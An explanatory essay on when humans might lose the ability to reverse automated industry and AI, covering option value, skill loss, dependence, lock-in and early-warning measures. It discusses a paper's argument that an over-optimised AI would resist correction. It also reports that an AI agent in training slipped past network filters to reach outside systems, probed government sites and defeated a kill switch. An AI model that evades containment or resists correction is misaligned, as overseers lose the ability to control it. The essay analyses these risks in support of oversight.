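Other writers use "point of no return" to mean the day when industry becomes self-sufficient, when nobody can stop it, when people can no longer live without it, or when it has killed everyone. These events need not happen in a fixed order.

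People already depend on industry that they can stop. About half the world's population eats food grown with synthetic fertiliser, so permanently ending its production would be a catastrophe, but governments could order a halt tomorrow. A small self-copying factory on the Moon could become self-sufficient before anyone on Earth needed anything it made, and people might still be able to switch it off by radio.

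An industry could also become impossible to stop before it was self-sufficient, a possibility Cotra takes seriously. Extinction could come first, without any of the other three, if a war fought with automated weapons killed everyone and the factories then broke down for lack of repairs. But Kokotajlo's date can come no later than extinction, since nobody can reduce a risk after everyone has died.

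None of the other four events is the same as permanently losing the ability to change industry's course. Extinction certainly causes that loss. Self-sufficiency makes it more likely by weakening people's bargaining power, and dependence does so by making a shutdown more harmful. Being unable to stop industry comes closest, but people might later regain the ability to stop it, as they could in box 3.

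It is also unclear whether people count as "unable" to switch AI systems off if they could do so but won't. The online essay *AI timelines and points of no return* defines a "soft" point of no return, at which people could still turn AI systems off in theory but no longer have enough geopolitical will to do it. Its author thinks this is about as hard to recover from as a "hard" one, and likely to come first. One commenter objects that political will fluctuates, so its absence today can't be a point of no return. The author replies that "soft" point of no return refers to a more lasting condition, in which AI interests have captured institutions so completely that no independent will to govern remains.

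The reply makes the definition consistent, but it also makes the soft point much harder to identify. A government that refuses to regulate AI this year may be captured, or it may change its mind after the next election. If public opinion keeps swinging back and forth, the country has passed the point only if people can never keep the control that each swing gives them. A single refusal to regulate is poor evidence of that.

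Another commenter would put the point of no return later, when even the powerful can't discover that an AI system is working against them, or can't act on the discovery. This usefully separates ignorance from weakness, since a single honest inspection could rescue people who don't know they should press a switch, but not people who have no switch.

### The value of keeping an option open

If nobody knows how automated industry will turn out, the ability to go back is valuable even if people never use it. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained why in 1974, and Claude Henry did so independently that year. Arrow and Fisher considered whether to permanently develop a natural area when people might later learn it was worth more than they had thought. They showed that someone who expects to learn more should be more reluctant to do what they can't undo, even if they don't mind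 taking risks.

Suppose a country can automate its industry permanently now, or wait and decide in the next period. Automating now gains £10 billion in the first period. In the second period it gains another £20 billion if the machines prove safe, which has a 70 per cent chance, and loses £40 billion if they don't. Everyone finds out which it is between the two periods. The average result of automating now, in billions of pounds, is

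10 + 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 40 = 12.

If the country waits, it gives up the first £10 billion, but it can automate only if the news is good:

0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 0 = 14.

Waiting is better, although automating now looks profitable. A planner who forgot that news was coming would miss this, because they would assume that the country had to decide without it in the second period too, and would value waiting at only 14 − 12 = £2 billion. The missing £12 billion is the value of being able to act on what people learn.

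The country might do better still by automating now in a way it could undo. Suppose that keeping trained crews and old plants through the first period costs £3 billion, and that with them the country can go back as soon as bad news arrives. The average result is then

10 − 3 + 0.7 × 20 = 21.

In this example, the country should be willing to pay up to £10 billion to make automation reversible, because if it cost more, waiting would be better. An optimisation-driven system would tend to cut that spending, as it cuts other slack.

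Keeping an option open isn't always better. If automating gained £15 billion in the first period instead of £10 billion, permanent automation would be worth £17 billion, more than waiting. Waiting also gains nothing if no news arrives before the country has to decide. And it can close off other options, for instance if a rival automates first and the country can never catch up. Heitzig and colleagues describe a similar choice as a "port dilemma", in which a boat can travel to a more attractive port but can't come back, so its crew must weigh a better place against a wider choice of places. Their map can be used to identify this choice, but not to determine which option is worth more.

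### What if control fades gradually?

All these definitions seem to assume a boundary, but people might lose control too gradually for there to be one. Kokotajlo acknowledges that influence might fade over several years, and that this could have begun long ago. If a country hands over one decision at a time, there may be no single decision that ended human control.

Suppose people have a 90 per cent chance of regaining full control if they try this year, and that the chance falls by a fifth each year. It drops below 50 per cent after three years, below 10 per cent after ten and below 1 per cent after 21. Anyone who wants a single date for the point of no return has to choose a percentage, and the choice can move the date by almost two decades.

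But a blurred boundary can still separate very different conditions, as dusk separates day from night. Heitzig and colleagues write that the borders of their river would be somewhat vague in the real world, although the regions they separate differ in kind. In the example, people in the first year should try to regain control, while people in the fortieth, with a chance of about one in 7,000, should probably put their effort into something else. The boundary is also sharper if control fades quickly. If the chance halved every month, it would fall from 90 per cent to below 1 per cent in seven months, and that year could reasonably be called "the point of no return".

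A more troublesome objection is that people might recognise the point only after passing it, because even a sharp boundary can be hard to see. In the automation equation, when r rises to 0.4, industry spends most of the next 16 years moving slowly past the level where the low state used to be. Someone looking only at the level of automation might think that industry had settled.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that this kind of ignorance is unavoidable for general-purpose AI. The argument starts from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimise for it. Developers train an AI on an imperfect measure of what they want, and the training is imperfect too. Up to some point, more optimisation brings the AI closer to what they want, and beyond it the results get worse. The paper also argues that nobody can locate that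 point in advance, and that a capable AI past it would resist correction. It concludes that developers need to limit optimisation, because continuing without a limit is liable to end in irreversible loss of control.

The argument gives a good reason to stay well back from a boundary that nobody can see. It is weaker as a forecast, because bad results become irreversible only if AI systems acquire both a motive to resist people and the power to do so, and the mathematics of Goodhart's law does not establish that they would. The argument also doesn't show where to set the limit. If the breaking point could be anywhere, a limit might be ten times too strict or too loose.

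Looking back may not settle the matter either. A successful return would prove that people had not passed the point, but short of extinction they could hardly ever confirm that they had. They would have to know that every action open to them would have failed, and even after a hundred failed attempts, one they never tried might have worked.

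## What would make a return impossible in practice?

People can measure how much harder a return is becoming, even if nobody can tell exactly where the point of no return lies. To take its factories back from machines, a country would need people who could run the factories, equipment they could use and enough food to last until they succeeded. It could lose each of these while the machines were working well.

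### Skills that fade

Airline pilots have worked alongside automation for decades. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment in which 16 of them flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different parts of the automation switched off. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, although only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the steering guidance display off. They did much worse at keeping track of the flight. Without the flight computer, only one of the 16 navigated the whole arrival without a significant error. When the experimenters blocked the airspeed sensors, 15 pilots flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and half of them set it off at least four times.

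Factory workers might have the same difficulty. After ten years of supervising an automatic chemical plant, they could probably still open a valve, but they might not know which one to open next. The cockpit study can't show how much skill the pilots had lost to automation, since nobody had tested them earlier. But the pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors, which suggests that people keep such skills better if they follow what the automation is doing.

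During a colonoscopy, AI can mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) cites a randomised trial in which this raised the share of examinations that found a precancerous growth from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that experienced doctors in Polish clinics performed without AI. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of these examinations before the clinics introduced AI and in 22.4 per cent afterwards.

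Sánchez treats this as a signal that needs more research, because other things may have changed at the same time. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London also warns against blaming AI alone. The clinics did 795 colonoscopies in the period before AI and 1,382 in the one after, so the doctors may simply have been busier.

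A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill among doctors who stopped using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before they had the AI and 27.2 per cent after they stopped using it. The less experienced doctors did better with the AI, and their results afterwards did not differ significantly from their results before it.

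Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when they did the unassisted examinations, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The loss may therefore be temporary. But the Norwegian result is imprecise. Its margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23 per cent, which would be almost as large as the Polish fall. Neither study lasted long enough to show how ten or twenty years of using AI would affect doctors' skills.

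Over such periods, retirement probably matters more than forgetting, because a rusty worker can practise but someone who never learned needs a teacher. Suppose a trade has equal numbers of workers of every age from 25 to 65 and stops training new ones. Half of its workers will have retired after 20 years, and all of them after 40.

### Know-how nobody wrote down

The United States once had to relearn how to make Fogbank, the code name for a material used in its nuclear warheads. A plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had produced it until 1989. In 2000 the government decided to refurbish the warheads and needed more. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found that the nuclear weapons agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the experts had retired or left.

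Engineers built a new plant and followed the old process as well as they could, but the product was faulty. Los Alamos National Laboratory later explained that one of the original ingredients had contained an essential impurity, which modern cleaning methods removed. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so even complete interviews with them would not have revealed it. Production resumed in 2008. According to the auditors, the problems cost $69 million and caused a delay of at least a year.

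The story is partly encouraging, since people did recover a technology they had lost. But they had some surviving records, a large budget and the rest of American industry to supply them, and the work on the old warheads was not urgent. People trying to restore hand-run steelworks, power stations and farms would face many such puzzles at once, with much less time for each.

Old equipment can disappear faster than old knowledge. A disused steelworks takes up land and needs guards and paint, so an optimisation-driven system would normally sell it for scrap. Rebuilding it would then require steel, which people might have to get from the automated industry they were trying to leave.

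### Dependence on what the system makes

The first factory to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air opened in Germany in 1913, and nobody then depended on it to survive. Farmers came to use its main product, synthetic fertiliser, and the population grew with the harvests. Jan Willem Erisman and colleagues estimated in 2008 that synthetic fertiliser fed 48 per cent of the world's people. The same share of today's population would be about four billion people.

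If the world stopped making synthetic fertiliser and its harvests halved, grain stocks, which equal roughly 30 per cent of a year's use, could make up the shortfall for about seven months. The first harvest would probably fall by less than half, because some nitrogen would remain in the soil, but people would still have very little time to change how they farmed.

Sri Lanka's government tried something like this in May 2021, when it banned imports of synthetic fertiliser to make all farming in the country organic. Rice harvests fell, the country had to import rice, and the government lifted most of the ban in November. The ban worsened an economic crisis that drove the president from office the following year. The government had the legal power to stop the use of fertiliser, but it could not sustain the ban for even a year.

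A slower exit would be more feasible. About a third of the calories in the world's crops go to feed animals, so people could need much less fertiliser if they ate less meat. They could also waste less food and grow more beans, which work with soil bacteria to take nitrogen from the air. Dependence on a system therefore limits how fast people can leave it, and they may be unable to leave if they have to do so faster.

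Dependence on a system need not stop people from changing how it works. Governments can make a fertiliser plant cut its pollution even though billions of people need fertiliser. They can do this partly because they could close the plant if its owner refused. If an automated industry produced nearly all of a country's food and electricity, a threat to close it would be much less believable.

### Why leaving gets more expensive

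Even if nobody would go hungry without it, a system can become hard to leave because other businesses have adapted to it. The economist W. Brian Arthur modelled this in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In his model, customers arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between two technologies, each of which becomes more attractive as more people use it.

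Suppose half of all new factory owners would make £10,000 more with hand-run equipment, and the other half would make £10,000 more with automated equipment. A system is also worth £1,000 more to a new owner for each factory by which it leads the other, because repairers and spare parts are easier to find. Once automation is more than ten factories ahead, even owners who would otherwise prefer hand-run equipment choose automation. Arthur showed that one technology will eventually get such a lead by chance, and that it may be the worse one in the long run.

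Reversing automation's lead costs more as the lead grows. When automation is 100 factories ahead, a government has to pay more than £90,000 to get a new owner who prefers hand-run equipment to choose it. When automation is 1,000 factories ahead, the government has to pay more than £990,000.

Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, apply the idea to AI. They describe how an organisation that gives work to an AI system cuts its staff, lets its procedures for unusual cases lapse and buys other software that expects the AI's output. They write this as

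m(t + 1) = m(t) + δs(t),

where m is how well everything else fits the AI system, s is the system's share of the work and δ is a positive constant. The description is plausible, but the equation assumes what it is supposed to explain. Since s can't be negative, m can never fall, so a system that everyone abandoned thirty years ago would fit today's businesses as well as it ever did.

The preprint has no data. Its main theorem is that people stay in charge if AI never gets authority over irreversible decisions, direct control of critical resources or the power to expand itself freely, which is nearly circular. The preprint also mentions an "uploaded source text", which suggests that a chatbot wrote some of it. The three powers it lists are reasonable things to watch, but it is weak evidence that lock-in will happen.

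*Superintelligence Strategy* makes a similar argument under the heading "Irreversible Entanglement". It compares AI to the power grid and predicts that switching AI off will become more disruptive as people's livelihoods depend on it and their skills fade. This combines three of the causes above, each of which can make the others worse. For example, a country with few trained farmers takes longer to replace automated farms, so it needs more stored food. But *Superintelligence Strategy* doesn't estimate how disruptive switching AI off would be or how fast the disruption would grow.

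The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have long argued that harmful lock-in is rare, because anyone who sees a better alternative can make money by organising the switch. Governments can organise one too, so lock-in is weakest where one authority can move everybody at once. In Sweden, no driver could have switched alone from driving on the left to driving on the right, and every new car and road sign made the change more expensive. But parliament decided on it in 1963, and the whole country switched in the early hours of 3 September 1967.

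### The arithmetic of dismantling

People who wanted to shrink a growing industry would have to remove machines faster than it built them. Suppose it has 1,000 machines and doubles every year. By the end of the year it has 2,000, so people must remove 1,000 of them, half the stock, merely to get back to where they started. If the industry doubles every T years, the share they must remove at each year's end is

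1 − 2<sup>−1/T</sup>.

If people removed machines once a year, they would have to remove 29 per cent of them to stop the growth of an industry that doubles every two years, and 75 per cent for one that doubles every six months. Spreading the work throughout the year would take fewer removals, because machines removed early would not build others. Holding the first industry at 1,000 machines would then take about 350 removals a year.

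A small difference at the start can decide the outcome. Suppose the industry doubles every year and people can remove 1,000 machines at the end of each year:

| Years | Machines left, starting with 900 | Machines left, starting with 1,100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 600 | 1,400 |
| 3 | 200 | 1,800 |
| 4 | 0 | 2,600 |

With 900 machines, people remove them all by the fourth year, but with 1,100 they fall further behind every year. If people have only this method and can't expand it, 1,000 machines is an exact point of no return. Each year of delay doubles the number of removals they need.

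People would do far better to stop the factories that build the machines than to dismantle the machines themselves. At the rates of wear in Binder's data, half of the machines would then wear out in roughly three to seven years. Stopping production is realistic today, while new AI chips depend on a few chip plants and quartz mines. It would be much less realistic if thousands of sites could each build everything they needed.

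Even then, people might win if they started early. Coypu, large South American rodents that breed all year round, escaped from British fur farms in the 1930s and spread through the marshes of East Anglia. In 1981 the government hired 24 trappers to get rid of them and promised a large bonus for finishing, so that nobody would leave a few alive to keep the job going. The coypu were gone by 1989, but they had not defended themselves, and nobody had needed them for food.

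### Reversals that worked

The phase-out of chemicals that damage the ozone layer is the best-known example of industries changing course worldwide. Countries have ended almost 99 per cent of production of the chemicals covered by a 1987 agreement. Substitutes were available, relatively few companies made the chemicals, and richer countries paid into a fund to help poorer ones switch. Cheating was also detectable. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical had been rising for several years. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions then fell.

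People can regain control of an industry long before they repair the damage it did. For example, some of the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer stay in the air for decades, and scientists expect the layer over Antarctica to recover only around the 2060s.

American carmakers changed direction even faster during the Second World War. They made more than three million cars in 1941 and almost none in 1943, when they were building aircraft, tanks and engines. After the war they went back to cars within months. The government guaranteed to buy the weapons, and the same workers and many of the same machine tools could make either. Some of the conversion was still slow. Ford started building its Willow Run bomber factory in 1941, but the factory didn't reach its peak of about one aircraft an hour until 1944.

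Germany also gave up nuclear power, which supplied more than a fifth of its electricity in 2010. It closed the last of its 17 reactors in April 2023. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the first closures cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly because pollution from coal plants killed people. Germany could bear the closures because it had other power stations, neighbours who sold it electricity and twelve years to finish.

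After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Japan took all its reactors out of service within 14 months, faster than Germany did, and imported much more gas to replace their output. It has since been able to restart some because it kept the reactors and many of the people who ran them. Germany has begun to dismantle its plants, which makes a return there much more expensive.

In all of these cases, an authority could give the order, workers could carry it out and people could live with the alternative. The cases are limited as evidence because the rest of industry kept working and supplied the replacement, such as new refrigerants or gas turbines. Nobody has ever replaced industry as a whole, and a country that wanted to stop relying on fully automated industry might have nowhere else to buy what it needed.

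### Halting AI itself

AI developers can still stop their own systems. On 20 September 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was training found a gap in the company's network filters and reached a public chatbot on the internet, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* reports that work resumed on 1 October, after 11 days. It was the company's second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

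The pause shows that a leading company will stop valuable work, at least briefly, when it finds that a safeguard has failed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, states that a central system can now cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Stopping has not always been this easy. The headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a "kill switch" failed.

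But the pause was an easy case, because one company owned the models and could give the order without asking its rivals, and nobody's food or heating depended on the training runs. An 11-day halt also costs far less than a permanent one. If AI systems were running most of a country's farms and power stations, the same order might still stop the computers in 35 seconds, but the government would have to reverse it within days unless people could take over the work.

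### Could people see it coming?

Some systems take longer and longer to recover from small disturbances as they approach the threshold where they tip from one state into another. Scientists call this statistical warning *critical slowing down*. A ball in a deep bowl soon rolls back to the bottom after a nudge. If the bowl gradually flattens, the ball returns more slowly, until it doesn't return at all.

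The simple model of automation in the last section behaves this way. Its pressure to automate, r, pushes industry over the threshold at 0.385. Close to the state where people do most of the work, a small disturbance shrinks at a rate of 3x<sup>2</sup> − 1, where x is the level of automation. Such a disturbance might be a strike that leads some firms to bring in machines for a while. If one unit of time is a year, the warning signs grow as follows:

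| Pressure (r) | Time for half the disturbance to fade | Correlation between one year and the next | Variance of random swings, compared with r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 months | 0.14 | 1 |
| 0.30 | 10 months | 0.42 | 2.3 |
| 0.38 | 3 years 8 months | 0.83 | 10.5 |

The last two columns are useful because they can be measured without causing a disturbance. They show ordinary fluctuations growing larger and each year's level becoming more like the previous year's.

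The method has worked in some experiments. Michael Pace and colleagues fertilised two American lakes to cause algal blooms and watched for these signs. They stopped fertilising one lake when the signs appeared, and its bloom soon faded, while the bloom in the other lake continued. The warning came early enough to act on, but the researchers knew what kind of change to expect, measured the lakes constantly and could stop the cause at once.

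The record outside experiments is much more mixed. Vishwesha Guttal and colleagues examined American share prices before several major crashes and found that the prices became more variable but did not recover more slowly. They concluded that the crashes were probably not this kind of transition. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings simulated populations that could collapse by chance, with no threshold approaching, and found that those that collapsed often showed the warning signs anyway. Researchers who study only systems that collapsed may therefore overestimate how well the signs work.

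False alarms would be a problem even with a fairly good test. Suppose a government monitors 100 industries, two of which are about to pass the point of no return. If the test catches 80 per cent of real cases and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others, it will raise about 11 alarms, and fewer than two of them will be real. Acting on every alarm would do a lot of unnecessary damage, but a government that got used to ignoring them might miss the real cases.

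Critical slowing down is also a useful warning only if the system approaches the tipping point slowly and there is a long record to measure. If an industry doubled every year, a measure that needed twenty years of data would be useless. Some losses give no such warning. For example, a plant's output may not change before the last crew that can run it by hand retires.

For those losses, it would be better to measure people's ability to take over directly. Governments and companies could track these quantities:

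| Quantity | Worrying sign |
|---|---|
| Plants that people ran by hand for at least a day in the past year | The number falls, or output drops further each time |
| Average age of the people who can repair the machinery without AI | It rises by almost a year every year |
| How long food, water and power would last after a shutdown | It is shorter than the time people need to restart older methods |
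| Cost of moving a factory to another system | It rises every year |
| Machines built each year, compared with how many people could disable | The first number overtakes the second |
| Time from an order to halt until the machines actually stop | It grows, or the halt fails |
| Share of deliberate errors that human reviewers catch | It falls |

The number of people that AI systems still need would belong on the same list. Shu and Wei also suggest tracking how often people overrule AI systems. A decline would be hard to interpret on its own, because the systems may have improved or people may have stopped checking them. Planting a few deliberate errors would show whether people are still checking.

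These figures could show that a country was approaching the point of no return while it still had time to train crews or build up stocks, though none would identify the exact point. Collecting them would also cost little compared with losing an industry.

The tests would have to include surprises. Casner and colleagues found that pilots whose airlines sometimes had them practice handling puzzling instrument failures did no better than other pilots with the failures in the simulator. They suggest the training may have covered only a few familiar faults. Similarly, a crew that rehearsed the same shutdown every spring could do it perfectly and still not know what to do when a different part of the plant failed.
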